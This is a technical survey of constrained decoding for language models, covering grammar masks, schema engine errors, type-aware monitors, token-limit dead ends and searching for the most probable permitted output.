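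For the kind of grammar that most programming languages use, the time to compute each mask can stay nearly constant as the text grows. Arjmandi's engine handles grammars that a standard compiler technique can parse without ambiguity, and in tests on texts of 16,000 tokens, its time per mask did not grow with position. A length limit also simplifies the problem in principle. Koo and colleagues note that if an output has at most 100 characters, brackets can nest at most 50 deep, so a finite automaton is enough, though it may be far larger than a pushdown automaton for the same grammar.

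### Models that fill in many positions at once

Diffusion language models predict a token for every position at once instead of writing from left to right. They begin with a row of blanks, fill it with predictions, keep some of them, blank out the others and repeat. In each round, the model gives every position its own probabilities and draws the tokens independently.

Masking each position separately can't enforce every rule when a model draws the positions independently. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) gives the example of a rule that permits only numbers. Both "1." and ".1" are numbers, so the masks must allow a point in either position, but the model can then produce "..".

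This method samples all positions in the row jointly. Suppose there are two positions, each equally likely to be a point or a 1, and the rule permits "1.", ".1" and "11". The method first works backwards through the rule's automaton to compute the chance that the rest of the row will satisfy the rule. This chance is 1 after a 1, because anything may follow, and 0.5 after a point, because only a 1 may follow. Multiplying these chances by the probabilities for the first position gives 0.5 for a 1 and 0.25 for a point, which rescale to 2/3 and 1/3. The method then draws the first position from these probabilities and the second from the characters the first allows. Each permitted text has probability 1/3, the same as under rejection sampling.

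An ordinary left-to-right mask would have returned ".1" half the time. The backward calculation is feasible here because, unlike in a model that writes from left to right, the probabilities at one position within a round don't depend on the token drawn at another.

Every row drawn this way is permitted, so the tokens the decoder keeps always have at least one permitted completion, and the final row is permitted too. The probabilities are exact only within each round, because exact sampling over the whole process is intractable, and only if the automaton is deterministic. If an automaton can accept the same text along several paths, the method still returns only permitted texts but oversamples those with more paths.

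On a test of function calls, the method raised the diffusion model Dream-7B's accuracy from 63.9% to 71.5% with greedy decoding and from 22.3% to 69.0% with sampling, and added less than 5% to the running time. The method covers only rules that a finite automaton can express. Earlier methods for grammars draw candidates and reject those that fail, so they can't guarantee a result within a fixed number of attempts. Automata can also become very large. For a related type of diffusion model, *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* (2026) dropped 10 of its initial 100 real data formats because regular expressions couldn't express them, and another 20 because their automata were too big.

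### Errors in working engines

The theorems describe an exact monitor, but an engine also has to translate the user's rule correctly. The most common rules are JSON schemas, which list the fields that data must contain and the values each field may take. Engines often support only some of the schema language's many features.

*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested several engines on the official JSON Schema test suite, which groups its cases into 45 categories. The table gives the number of categories in which each engine failed at least once. An engine is too strict if it rejects valid data and too permissive if it accepts invalid data.

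| Engine | Could not process the schema | Too strict | Too permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 25 | 7 | 1 |
| llama.cpp | 37 | 18 | 7 |
| Outlines | 42 | 16 | 8 |
| XGrammar | 3 | 5 | 38 |

XGrammar rejected few schemas, but it often left part of the rule unenforced. This is more serious than the permissiveness of the monitors described earlier, which causes only dead ends as long as the final check is correct. An engine that ignores a condition altogether also allows the end token after text that violates the condition, so the decoder returns forbidden output. When an engine refused a schema, the user at least knew there was no guarantee.

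Geng and colleagues also collected 9,558 schemas from real software. Among the large schemas from GitHub, XGrammar accepted 69% but produced valid output for only 28%. Guidance accepted 60% and produced valid output for 41%. OpenAI's service accepted only 9% but produced valid output for all of those. These figures combine several kinds of failure, including timeouts. They also come from one small model and one attempt per schema for the open engines, so a valid output doesn't prove that the engine enforced the whole schema.

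Picard's later test, in *Comparing the Quality of Structured Generation Engines*, directly compared the masks of three engines on 5,047 schemas to find tokens that some engines allowed and others blocked. When an engine allowed a disputed token, the test let that engine finish the text and then validated the result. For example, if an engine allowed a slash after "2026" in a date and finished with "2026/05/26", the slash was an error because the standard requires hyphens.

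Across 431,966 positions, each with a vocabulary of about 151,000 tokens, XGrammar wrongly accepted 3,417,108 tokens and wrongly rejected 90,877. LLGuidance wrongly accepted only 429 but wrongly rejected 1,470,773. Even XGrammar's wrong acceptances amount to roughly one in 19,000 accept-or-reject decisions, but a single wrong acceptance can be enough to produce a forbidden output.

Picard works for the company that makes the third engine, dotjson, which had no proven errors. The company also chose which disagreements to exclude as deliberate design choices, including more than three million for its own engine. And the test can't detect a mistake that all three engines share, so zero proven errors doesn't mean dotjson is exact.

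Engines do much better on rules that they fully support. Li and colleagues tested five engines on 1,000 samples each of Java, Go and SQL, and most handled more than 99% correctly. One engine, Formatron, accepted only about 67% of the SQL samples because it rejected a common way of renaming columns. For the JSON part of the test, the researchers kept only schemas that a reference parser handled correctly, so those results provide little evidence about unsupported features.

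No engine's code appears to have a machine-checked proof of correctness. Koo and colleagues prove their construction on paper, and Arjmandi pairs each of his guarantees with a test. His fast engine has to produce the same masks, bit for bit, as a simple reference program of about 140 lines that tries every token. Random testing revealed that a mask cache shared between databases could apply one database's table names to another. A real database exposed a different fault within 100 outputs. It had a column called `Official_ratings_(millions)`, but the grammar didn't allow brackets in column names, so the model could begin the name and then find every token masked. The engine now checks all names against the grammar before it starts.

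## Rules about what a program does

A grammar describes the form of a text, but many rules for programs concern meaning. A program should use only names that exist, pass each function the right type of argument, and never divide by zero. Researchers call enforcing such rules during generation "semantic constrained decoding". It is harder than enforcing a grammar, because no grammar can express these rules and, for some of them, no exact monitor can exist.

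### What a grammar cannot express

A grammar cannot enforce even the rule that a program must declare each name before using it. If we delete everything from a program except one declared name, a separator, and a later use of that name, the permitted texts are those with the same word on both sides, such as `ab#ab`. A pushdown automaton stores the first word on its stack with the b on top of the a, so it can only compare the letters in reverse order. It can recognise texts like `ab#ba` but not `ab#ab`. Zhang and colleagues use this reduction to prove that no single fixed grammar permits exactly the programs that declare every name before using it. Robert Floyd made a similar observation about the programming language ALGOL 60 in 1962.

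Type safety depends on declarations too, since whether `x + 1` is correct depends on how the program declared `x`. Freedom from division by zero also depends on values. In C, `16 / num` is safe inside an `if (num != 0)` block but may be unsafe outside it. Even a finished program can be impossible to judge by this rule, because the division may follow a calculation whose result no general method can predict. Checkers therefore accept only programs they can prove safe.

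### Why partial programs are harder to judge

For other rules, checking a finished program is routine. But Nagy and colleagues point out that even then, whether a partial program can be completed to satisfy the rule is undecidable in general. This means no procedure can give the right answer for every partial program.

Suppose a rule permits only outputs that consist of a computer program, a dividing line, and a complete log of the program's run, ending at the step where it stops. A computer can easily check a finished output by replaying the run and comparing it with the log. But when the decoder has written only the program and the dividing line, the output can be completed if and only if the program eventually stops. Deciding that for every program is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable, so this rule has no exact monitor.

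The hard part is proving that a prefix has no completion. A computer that tries every continuation in order of length will eventually find a completion if one exists, but it may search forever if none does. A practical monitor has to stop searching and then either reject the prefix, which makes it strict, or accept it, which makes it permissive. Alternatively, the designer can restrict the language until the question becomes decidable. A final test on finished programs, as in Nagy and colleagues' general algorithm, keeps the decoder sound in all these cases.

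### Grammars that change during generation

A fairly simple way to enforce the rule about names is to rebuild part of the grammar as the program grows. Zhang and colleagues' system keeps a list of the names that exist at each point. The list comes from the database when the model is writing a query, while in a program the system adds each name once the model has declared it. When the model is about to refer to something, the system inserts the current list into the grammar. For example, if a program has declared the memory buffers `A_shared`, `B_shared` and `C_local`, the next buffer reference has to be one of those three.

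The theorem guarantees that every reference in a completed program names something that exists at that point. It assumes that the masking engine follows the grammar exactly, which the researchers tested but did not prove, and that the system records declarations correctly. The guarantee does not hold when the list is empty, because the system then falls back to an ordinary grammar.

They also prove that no finite collection of grammars prepared in advance can do the same. There are infinitely many possible sets of declared names, so two different sets would have to share a grammar. That grammar would either allow an undeclared name or block a declared one.

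On 60 database questions, a model with 0.6 billion parameters returned the right result every time under this mask. When the prompt listed the legal columns instead, the model was right 93.3% of the time and invented four columns. Token generation was 10.6% to 17.8% slower with this mask than with ordinary grammar masking. The mask can't prevent the model from choosing the wrong legal column, so the score was perfect partly because the questions were simple.

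### Searching for the right type

A list of names is not enough to guarantee type safety, because the type of an unfinished expression can still change. In the earlier `parseInt(num` example, adding `.toString()` converts the number to the string that `parseInt` requires.

Mündler and colleagues built a monitor, which they call a prefix automaton, that reads a program one character at a time. It tracks every way of parsing the text so far, along with the declared variables and the type required at the current position. Every state it can reach has a continuation that leads to a finished, well-typed program, so the monitor accepts a prefix whenever at least one state remains.

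To maintain this property, the monitor must compute which types an unfinished expression can still reach. It searches a graph in which each point is a type and each arrow is an operation. From "number", `.toString` leads to a function that returns a string, and calling that function leads to "string". That is the required type, so the monitor accepts `.toString()`. It rejects `, 10)`, which would end the argument while it is still a number.

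The graph can be infinite. TypeScript values have a built-in function called `valueOf`, which returns the value itself. If `f` is a function that returns a string, then `f.valueOf` is a function that returns a function that returns a string, and adding `.valueOf` again gives an even longer type. To make sure the search ends, the algorithm skips types more complex than the starting type or the goal, unless they contain a basic type not yet explored.

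Every arrow on a successful path stands for real code, and simple constants can fill in any arguments that the code needs, so a successful search always corresponds to an actual continuation. Skipping types can't create a false path, but it can make the search miss a real one, so the monitor occasionally blocks a well-typed program.

This theorem covers a small core language. The researchers extended the monitor to a larger part of TypeScript but did not extend the formal proof. They checked the extension with about 400 unit tests and frequent comparisons with the official compiler.

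One evaluation of type constraints used six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters and two standard sets of programming tasks. The constraints reduced the number of programs that failed to compile by 74.8% on one set and 56.0% on the other. Removing every syntax error would have reduced it by only 9.0% and 4.8%. The improvement in working programs was much smaller, because a well-typed program can still compute the wrong thing. For Gemma 2 27B on the first set, compilation failures fell from 15 to 2, but the share of programs that passed their tests rose only from 69.5% to 71.2%.

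These figures come from a favourable setup. Because the monitor doesn't support all of TypeScript, the researchers kept every program that compiled without constraints and used constrained decoding only for the rest. The figures therefore measure how many failures the method can repair, but not how often it would block a good program if always on. The remaining failures don't contradict the theorem. For example, generation stopped after 300 seconds, and a program cut off at that point was returned unfinished.

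### Pruning a space of syntax trees

Mündler and colleagues' monitor enforces one rule and has to deal with the details of program text. Nagy and colleagues' system, ChopChop, lets a user write different rules as functions on syntax trees, which show how the parts of a program fit together. The tree for 5+7, for example, is a sum with two numbers below it.

Recall the task of writing a sum of odd integers whose total is even, where 1+2 is completable but 1+2+ is not. ChopChop checks the prefix 1+2 in four steps:

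1. It splits the text into numbers and symbols. More digits may follow, so there are two readings: either the second number is 2, or it is a longer number that starts with 2.
2. It describes every syntax tree that a continuation could produce. There are infinitely many, but the description is finite because it can refer to itself: a sum is either a number or a sum plus a number.
3. It applies the user's pruners, which are functions that remove trees that break a rule. One pruner keeps only numbers that end in an odd digit. This removes the reading in which the second number is 2, but keeps longer numbers such as 21. The other keeps a sum only if its two parts are both odd or both even.
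4. It checks whether any tree is left. The tree for 1+21 is, so ChopChop accepts the prefix.

After 1+2+, the second number has to be 2. The first pruner then removes every tree, and ChopChop rejects the prefix.

These two pruners are exact, because the second only has to track whether each part is odd or even. Types are harder because there are infinitely many of them, and the set of well-typed programs has no finite description of the kind ChopChop uses. Nagy and colleagues' type pruner therefore keeps every well-typed program and some ill-typed ones, which makes the monitor permissive.

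The pruner approximates when it handles function calls. An unfinished function name could become functions with many argument types, so the pruner ignores the argument until the name is complete. This loses little, because the model writes the name before the argument. The pruner also ignores the details of types nested more than three levels deep, but the researchers found no such types in the models' programs.

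In their second application, a model has to rewrite a short program as an equivalent one. Equivalence is undecidable in general, so they used a narrower definition in which two programs are equivalent if a fixed list of rewriting rules, such as swapping the two sides of an addition, can turn one into the other. They describe their monitor as exact for this definition.

They tested three models at five temperatures (settings that control how random the sampling is), on 10 rewriting tasks and 72 TypeScript tasks:

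| Decoding method | Equivalent programs, out of 150 | TypeScript programs that compiled, out of 1,080 |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 26 | 781 |
| Grammar only | 39 | 651 |
| ChopChop | 124 | 932 |
| Mündler and colleagues' tool | not tested | 1,035 |

In one rewriting task where the grammar was the only constraint, CodeLlama-7B wrote an English sentence that happened to parse as a series of function calls. ChopChop rejected such text because the words were not defined names. On TypeScript, using the grammar alone did worse than using no constraint, probably because the grammar covered only a small part of the language and blocked programs that would have compiled. Mündler and colleagues' tool supports more of the language, which explains most of its lead over ChopChop.

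Most of ChopChop's failures were runs that didn't finish within 150 seconds. In one TypeScript program constrained only by the grammar, the model declared a constant and later tried to change it. ChopChop would allow the declaration and block the change. Nagy and colleagues found that a model rarely recovers after a conflict like this. It may write blank space or comments, or deeply nested arithmetic that slows the monitor until time runs out. On average, checking TypeScript added 64 to 204 milliseconds per token, while CodeLlama-13B needed 81 milliseconds to generate a token without constraints.

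### Scripts that run without errors

A well-typed program can still crash or run forever. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (Li, Rahili and Zhao, 2025) rules out both by restricting the language. In its example, a model writes new abilities for video game characters while the game is running. Each script has to work the first time because no programmer sees it before the game runs it.

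Their language, sLua, is a simplified version of the scripting language Lua in which every variable has a declared type. It has no recursive functions, null pointers (references to missing objects) or data structures that can grow. The system also limits how many times a loop can repeat. These restrictions ensure that every script stops, which avoids the halting problem.

The monitor is a tree of small parsers, each responsible for one construct. When the system creates a parser, it fills in the names that are valid at that point. A parser for string expressions, for instance, receives the variables and functions that can produce a string. If the program could continue in several ways, the tree has a branch for each, and as the model writes, the system removes the branches that don't fit the text.

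At each step, the tree produces a regular expression for the next piece of the program. Once a text matches this expression, adding more characters must not produce another match, or the system couldn't tell when the piece was complete. A pattern for "one or more digits" breaks this rule because it still matches after each new digit. The expression for a number therefore includes the symbol that comes after it, such as a closing bracket or a plus sign, and the model ends the number by writing that symbol.

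The main theorem states that every script the decoder completes will run without errors in the game engine and eventually stop. This depends on the language restrictions and on the design of the 55 functions that scripts can use to affect the game. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the decoder will complete a script.

This gap showed up in tests where Qwen2.5-32B-Coder generated groups of up to eight linked scripts, with 10 runs for each of eight prompts. The constrained decoder had the highest success rate of the methods tested and failed only when the output passed 1,500 tokens, usually because the model had started repeating itself.

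When models could retry after an error, scripts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet without constraints received the highest quality scores in 38 of 80 runs, compared with 33 for scripts from the constrained Qwen model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also assigned the scores, so they may be biased towards its own scripts. Decoding was slower with constraints, at 7.64 tokens per second compared with 18.89 without them.

### Translating a partial program into logic

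Restricting the language is not an option when the program has to be in C. Consider this unfinished C function, from Maghera and colleagues:

`void foo(int num) { int *x = malloc(sizeof(int)); *x = 16 / num;`

The function calls `malloc`, which returns a null pointer if no memory is available, and then writes to that memory without checking the pointer. It also divides by `num`, which could be zero. Code added later can't fix either mistake, so the monitor should have blocked them. If the function had returned early when `x` was null or `num` was zero, the same line would have been safe.

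ChopChop is a poor fit for this rule because its trees would need a separate symbol for each combination of values the variables could have, which is far too many. AGDecode, Maghera and colleagues' system, turns the partial program into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, which searches for values that make the formulas true.

The translation starts from an attribute grammar, a grammar with rules for computing facts about each part of a program. For example, the rule for division computes the result from its two operands and requires the second to be non-zero. The syntax tree has a hole wherever the program is unfinished. AGDecode gives each hole a variable for the grammar rule that might fill it and leaves the facts about that part unknown.

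The paper illustrates this with a toy language that can't add strings. Suppose the program so far is `str foo = "bar"`, which declares `foo` as a string. The text `"bar"` could be the whole value or the start of an addition. The solver rules out the addition because it could never produce a string, but treating `"bar"` as the whole value satisfies every formula, so AGDecode accepts the prefix.

Maghera and colleagues prove that, with an ideal solver, AGDecode is an exact monitor. An ideal solver always returns the correct yes or no, but a real one may also return "unknown" or run out of time. The paper describes three modes:

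| Mode | Action when the solver returns "unknown" | Resulting monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal oracle | none, since this never happens by assumption | exact |
| Conservative | reject the token | strict (sound but incomplete) |
| Speculative | accept the token and check again when the prefix is longer | permissive (not immediately sound) |

The paper's basic assumption about real solvers is only that every "no" answer is correct. The conservative mode can guarantee that every accepted prefix can be completed only if every "yes" is correct too.

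### What Maghera and colleagues proved and what they ran

The researchers tested AGDecode in speculative mode. They chose 77 tasks that involve memory and pointers from a standard set of 161 C++ tasks and converted them to C. CodeLlama-13B, an open model from 2023, generated the programs at three temperatures, and the prompt included an instruction to check pointers before using them. The rules covered null pointers, division by zero and variables used before they have a value. The solver, Z3, had a limit of five seconds per query.

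Between 21.7% and 25.4% of queries reached this limit, depending on the temperature. Since the system accepted these tokens, a better measure is their share of all accepted queries, which was 35% to 45%. The decoder therefore moved on from more than a third of the accepted prefixes without confirmation from the solver. Conservative mode would have rejected all of these tokens, including any correct ones.

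When the solver reached an answer, half of the rejections took no more than two milliseconds, while a typical acceptance took one to two seconds. The time depended more on where the program broke off than on its length. After `arr[i`, for example, the solver had to consider every expression that could begin with `i`. By the end of the statement, the expression was fixed and the query was much simpler.

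A later check can confirm all the tokens that the system accepted while waiting. If the check fails, the decoder has to backtrack, which this version of AGDecode could not do. Any of the unconfirmed tokens might have caused the failure, so a backtracking system would also need a way to decide which one to replace.

Some mistakes were hard to recover from even without a timeout. If the model wrote `arr[` before checking that `arr` was not null, the monitor could block the bracket and the model could write a check such as `arr == NULL` instead. But if the model wrote `*arr`, blocking `arr` left the star in place, and only a pointer already known to be safe could follow it. In almost all such cases, the program could not be fixed.

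The evidence that AGDecode enforces its rules comes mostly from individual examples. In one, the solver accepted a program that used an array after the line `assert(arr)`, which stops the program if `arr` is null. When the researchers deleted that line, the monitor blocked the array access. They don't report how many of the 77 programs the model finished or how many of those were safe.

The proofs give stronger guarantees than the tests, but they cover a different system. Maghera and colleagues checked the core theorems in Rocq, software that verifies each step of a proof. These theorems relate formulas about partial programs to the attribute grammar, and the guarantee of exactness assumes an ideal solver. The checked proofs don't cover the Python code that produces the formulas, Z3 itself, or the handwritten rules for C, which could contain errors. Those rules also lack a full model of memory,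 so the system can't guarantee memory safety in general.

Maghera and colleagues conclude that checking every token is mostly impractical with current solvers. They suggest letting the model continue when a query times out, relying on checks at the ends of statements, and backtracking if a check fails.

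## Dead ends and token limits

An exact mask ensures that every prefix can be completed into a permitted output, but the decoder can still stop before completing one. The most common reason is the token limit. Suppose the rule permits only balanced brackets, each token is a single bracket, and the decoder has written `(((` with two tokens left. Three closing brackets would complete the text, so an exact mask allows the prefix. But the decoder can write only two, so it has reached a dead end and any text it returns will be forbidden.

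The mistake came one token earlier, when the decoder opened a third bracket. After `((`, it had three tokens left and needed two to close the brackets. The third bracket left it with two tokens and three brackets to close. A mask that compared the tokens left with the tokens needed would have removed the opening bracket and allowed only `)`.

Raising the token limit doesn't help if the text never ends. JSON allows any amount of whitespace between its elements, so a decoder can write spaces forever without breaking the format's rules. OpenAI's developer guide *Structured outputs* describes this happening in JSON mode, an older feature that enforces valid JSON but no particular schema. If the prompt doesn't ask for JSON, the model may write "an unending stream of whitespace" up to the token limit. The API therefore returns an error if the word "JSON" appears nowhere in the conversation.

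A permissive monitor causes a third kind of failure, in which the decoder runs out of allowed tokens however large its budget is. This happens after abb in the two-letter language.

### Measuring the distance to a permitted output

Collura and colleagues add the missing comparison to grammar masking in their system, SWYB. For any prefix, SWYB must compute how many more tokens would complete the text. For a grammar, this number depends on the state and stack of a pushdown automaton, and the number of possible stacks is infinite.

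SWYB therefore prepares a "pushdown summary", which covers only stacks up to a chosen height. For each combination of state and stack, the summary records whether the automaton can reach an accepting state and how many tokens that would take (the distance). To calculate the distance, SWYB first finds the fewest tokens that can write the shortest form of each terminal (a basic unit of the grammar, such as a bracket, a number or a keyword). It then works backwards from the accepting states and adds up these counts along the route that needs the fewest tokens. In the bracket language, one open bracket has distance 1, two have distance 2, and so on.

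Preparing the summary took 0.42 seconds for a small logical language with stacks up to 50 high. For SQL, it took 3 hours and 40 minutes with stacks up to 13 high, which is enough for three nested queries. SWYB can reuse the summary for every prompt with the same grammar.

During generation, SWYB runs a beam search. With K tokens left, it extends each unfinished text as follows:

1. It collects the model's most probable next tokens and adds the first token of each terminal that the automaton could read next.
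2. It runs each candidate through the automaton to find the resulting state and stack.
3. It discards the candidate if the distance from there is more than K − 1, because the candidate itself uses one token.
4. It ranks the remaining candidates by the model's scores, with a bonus meant to favour progress towards a permitted output, and keeps the best few texts.

After `((` with three tokens left, SWYB discards an opening bracket because it would lead to distance 3, and only 2 tokens would remain. It allows a closing bracket, which leads to distance 1.

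### Why SWYB always finishes

SWYB is sound because it returns a text only when the automaton accepts it. The harder part of its theorem is that it always returns an output if the initial distance fits within the budget.

The proof shows that after every step, at least one text in the beam is either permitted or has a distance no greater than the number of tokens left. This holds at the start by assumption. Suppose it holds with K tokens left. If the text is already permitted, SWYB carries it over unchanged. If not, some continuation of at most K tokens makes it permitted. The automaton proposes the first token of that continuation, so SWYB considers it even if the model gives it almost no probability. The rest of the continuation has at most K − 1 tokens, so this candidate passes the test. The ranking may still drop it, but only in favour of candidates that have passed the same test. When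 no tokens are left, the distance must be zero, so at least one text in the beam is permitted.

This argument fails if SWYB ever underestimates a distance. If it gave `(((` a distance of 2, it would allow the third bracket with two tokens left and reach the dead end. An overestimate is safe, because it only makes SWYB close the brackets earlier than necessary. (A* search needs the opposite kind of estimate, one that is never too high.)

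SWYB can overestimate the distance to a completion. If the vocabulary contains the token `)))`, that token alone completes `(((`, but SWYB counts one token for each of the three terminals and gets 3. With two tokens left, it would reject the prefix even though a completion fits. A distance above the budget therefore proves that no completion fits only if the distance is exact. In one passage, Collura and colleagues write as if such a distance ruled out any completion within the summary, but they later explain that a large distance doesn't rule out a shorter completion. If the initial distance exceeds the budget, SWYB reports only that it can't certify a completion.

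The published test also leaves half-written terminals out of the distance. It uses only the automaton's state and stack, which don't change until a terminal is complete. Suppose a value can be either `0` or `maintenance`, `maintenance` takes four tokens, and three tokens are left. If the model writes the first token of `maintenance`, the computed distance is still 1, because `0` would fit there. But the word needs three more tokens and only two are left. For the theorem to hold, an implementation must count the tokens needed to finish the word.

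### What the tests showed

Collura and colleagues tested SWYB with a limit of 120 tokens on 100 JSON tasks, 1,034 database questions and 6,185 instructions for drones. For the drone instructions, the model had to write formulas in linear temporal logic, a language for conditions such as "visit this room before that one". The baselines included several masking engines, a sampling method, and a procedure that generated ten outputs and discarded the invalid ones. The table gives the best baseline for each model.

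| Task and measure | Decoder | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON that follows the schema | No constraint | 57.1% | 49.4% | 87.4% |
| | Best baseline | 90.0% | 90.0% | 89.0% |
| | SWYB | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SQL that returns the right result | No constraint | 53.8% | 46.3% | 61.4% |
| | Best baseline | 59.2% | 49.4% | 61.5% |
| | SWYB | 61.1% | 51.5% | 62.8% |
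| Correct temporal-logic formulas | No constraint | 22.1% | 9.6% | 30.9% |
| | Best baseline | 24.4% | 15.2% | 31.0% |
| | SWYB | 29.6% | 22.1% | 31.6% |

All of SWYB's outputs were grammatical, as the theorem predicts. Raising SynCode's limit from 120 to 512 tokens increased its share of grammatical JSON on Llama 3.1 8B from 88% to 100%, so the token limit had caused those failures. But only 83% of its outputs followed the schema, and a limit of 4,096 tokens didn't improve this. SynCode can't have been enforcing the whole schema, because an exact mask for it would have blocked violations at any length. SWYB, in contrast, used a separate grammar for each schema. The researchers attribute SynCode's result to the lack of a distance signal, but that can't explain why finished outputs broke the schema.

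The guarantee doesn't depend on the beam search, but the quality of the output does. When SWYB kept only one text at a time on Llama 3.1 8B, every SQL query was still grammatical, but the share that returned the right result fell from 60.9% to 22.2%, far worse than the model did without constraints. With a single text, SWYB has to use a token proposed by the automaton whenever the model's preferred token fails the test. A wider beam makes this less common. SWYB was also slow, taking 6 to 13 seconds per query, while the unconstrained models took less than a second.

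### The same test for other kinds of rule

*TruncProof* (Kato and Tarashima, 2026) uses a similar test for LL(1) grammars, where a parser can always choose the right rule by looking at the next terminal. JSON has such a grammar, but many languages that SWYB can handle do not. An LL(1) parser's stack lists the parts of the text still to come, so TruncProof can estimate the distance by adding up a precomputed minimum for each part.

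In the TruncProof experiments, the token limit was only 10% above the length of the reference answer. Under the other methods, only 1% to 36% of outputs were valid JSON, mainly because the models used up tokens on blank space. With TruncProof, all of them were valid. But with greedy decoding on Gemma2-2B, only 21% exactly matched the reference answer, compared with 22% for the masking engine Outlines. Making outputs valid without making more of them correct can be worse for the receiving program, which would have raised an error on a broken output but accepts a wrong one. Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out complete endings before choosing each token, raised the share of exact matches to 58% but took 20 times as long.

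In *TRIDENT*, Collura, Tit and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier method, which they later renamed ABS, for rules that a finite automaton can express. One example rule requires the words "cat" and "politician" to appear before the text ends. The words take one and three tokens and the end token takes one, so the initial distance is 5. ABS uses these distances to prune a beam search and to push the model towards the missing words. In a test that required given words in a given order, Llama 8B with ABS complied every time. Without enforcement, OpenAI's GPT-4o complied in 73.9% of cases and its reasoning model o1 in 99.8%.

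Half-written words can also make the check too strict. Suppose the model has written "cat" and has four tokens left, exactly enough for "politician" and the end token. After the first token of "politician", three tokens are left, but the automaton's distance stays at 4 until the word is complete. The published pseudocode, read literally, would reject that token and every other one. The method starts pushing the model towards missing words well before the limit, which may be why the tests didn't expose this problem.

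The engine in *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* computes the exact distance for finite automata by searching for the shortest path in whole tokens. Its mask allows a token exactly when some permitted ending would still fit in the remaining token budget. No less restrictive mask can give the guarantee, because choosing any token this mask blocks would lead to a dead end. On the tested schemas, the budget had no effect until the last 17 to 38 tokens.

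In a test of JSON outputs under tight but feasible token limits, this engine produced valid data in 90 of 90 cases, compared with 3 of 90 without accounting for the limit. In one task, which was to describe an event, the output listed three attendees with a limit of 320 tokens. With 48, it listed only one, named "Dr.", and with 32 the list was empty. All three outputs are valid, but the last one contains nothing to show a program that the event had attendees.

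For recursive formats, such as trees, the engine counts the bytes still needed instead of the tokens. Every token covers at least one byte, so this count never underestimates the number of tokens needed, but it can block tokens that would have been safe. Valid outputs rose from 2 to 54 out of 61. The proof for these formats applies only when the number of bytes needed at the start does not exceed the token limit.

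### What commercial interfaces promise

OpenAI's guide to its structured-output feature promises that a model will always follow the developer's schema, but it also lists exceptions. The response may reach the token limit, a content filter may interrupt it, or the model may refuse the request for safety reasons. The interface reports refusals in a separate field and gives a reason when a response stops early, so a program can check for these cases before it reads the data. *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, OpenAI's launch announcement, limits the promise to responses that contain no refusal and have not been interrupted.

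The AI company Anthropic makes a similar promise in *Structured outputs*, which says that constrained decoding makes responses "always valid" and that developers don't need to retry because of schema violations. But Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons* describes a separate stop code for requests that its model Claude refuses on safety grounds, and Anthropic also tells developers how to handle a refusal that arrives while a response is streaming. *Claude API Structured Output*, a third-party guide, warns that refusals and token limits can produce responses that don't match the schema.

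Other providers also have problems with truncation. Together AI's September 2025 support page, *Troubleshooting structured output generation*, lists incomplete JSON, unfinished strings and repeated line breaks as common symptoms, and recommends first checking the token limit.

Providers could remove the exception for token limits, at least for formats where they can compute a safe distance, but it isn't obvious that they should. A response marked as cut off shows the developer that data is missing, while a valid record with an empty list of attendees hides the omission.

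Refusals need a different solution, because the schema may have no way to express them. A developer can add one, such as a "cannot answer" field, which also helps with ordinary requests that don't fit the schema. OpenAI warns that a model may invent values if the input is unrelated to the schema, and suggests telling it to return empty values or a fixed sentence instead.

### Backtracking and fallbacks

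A decoder that has no reliable distance can backtrack from a dead end by deleting recent tokens and trying others. From `(((` with two tokens left, deleting one bracket is enough. A token limit makes the number of possible texts finite, so a systematic search will eventually find a permitted output if one exists. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10⁵⁰ texts of ten tokens, so the search may take far too long unless dead ends appear soon after the mistakes that cause them. Kato and Tarashima raise this objection to IterGen, a system that regenerates its output until the result is acceptable but can't guarantee success in a reasonable number of attempts. Backtracking also can't take back text a user has already read or a payment an agent has already made.

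A fixed fallback gives a stronger guarantee and is much simpler. The developer writes one permitted output in advance, such as `{"status":"no_result"}`, and the software returns it whenever decoding fails. If the final test is correct and decoding has a time limit, the system always returns a permitted output, even if the monitor is poor.

The fallback also has to be safe to act on. In a medical record, `{"allergies":[]}` may satisfy the schema, but a doctor would take it to mean that the patient has no allergies. An explicit "no result" value avoids this if the schema allows it and the receiving program can handle it.

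A decoder can also update its fallback as it writes, storing with each prefix one completion that fits within the remaining token budget. It accepts a new token only if it can find such a completion for the longer prefix. If it can't find one for any token the model proposes, it writes out the stored completion. The output keeps everything the model has written, but the ending comes from the grammar and may have nothing to do with the request.

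## Searching for the most probable permitted output

A decoder that falls back on a stored completion always returns a permitted output, but often an improbable one. Masking can also return an improbable output, because it doesn't account for the probability of the endings after each token. To find the most probable permitted output, a decoder has to compare unfinished texts by the best outputs they could still become, as A* search does.

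### Turning probabilities into costs

Search algorithms usually minimise a sum, but the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. A token with probability p gets the score −ln p, which is 0 for a certain token, 0.693 for a probability of 0.5 and 2.303 for a probability of 0.1. An output's score is the sum of its tokens' scores, and the most probable output has the lowest score.

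Suppose a model begins with token x or token y, and the rule permits only one ending after each:

| Output | Probability | Cost of first token | Cost of ending | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and its ending | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0.511 | 2.303 | 2.813 |
| y and its ending | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 0.916 | 0.105 | 1.022 |

(The totals come from unrounded costs.) The mask allows both first tokens because each can begin a permitted output. Greedy decoding then chooses x, after which only one ending is allowed. The decoder therefore returns an output with probability 0.06, although another permitted output has probability 0.36.

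A search has to calculate these costs from the model's original probabilities. After x, the mask rescales the probability of the only permitted ending from 0.1 to 1, which would reduce the ending's cost to 0. With rescaled probabilities, the output starting with x would have a total cost of 0.511 and the one starting with y 0.916, so even a perfect search would choose the output starting with x, which is less probable under the original model.

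### How A* works

Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, studied how to find the cheapest route from a starting point to any of several goals. Their algorithm, A*, keeps a list of places it could explore next and always takes the one with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

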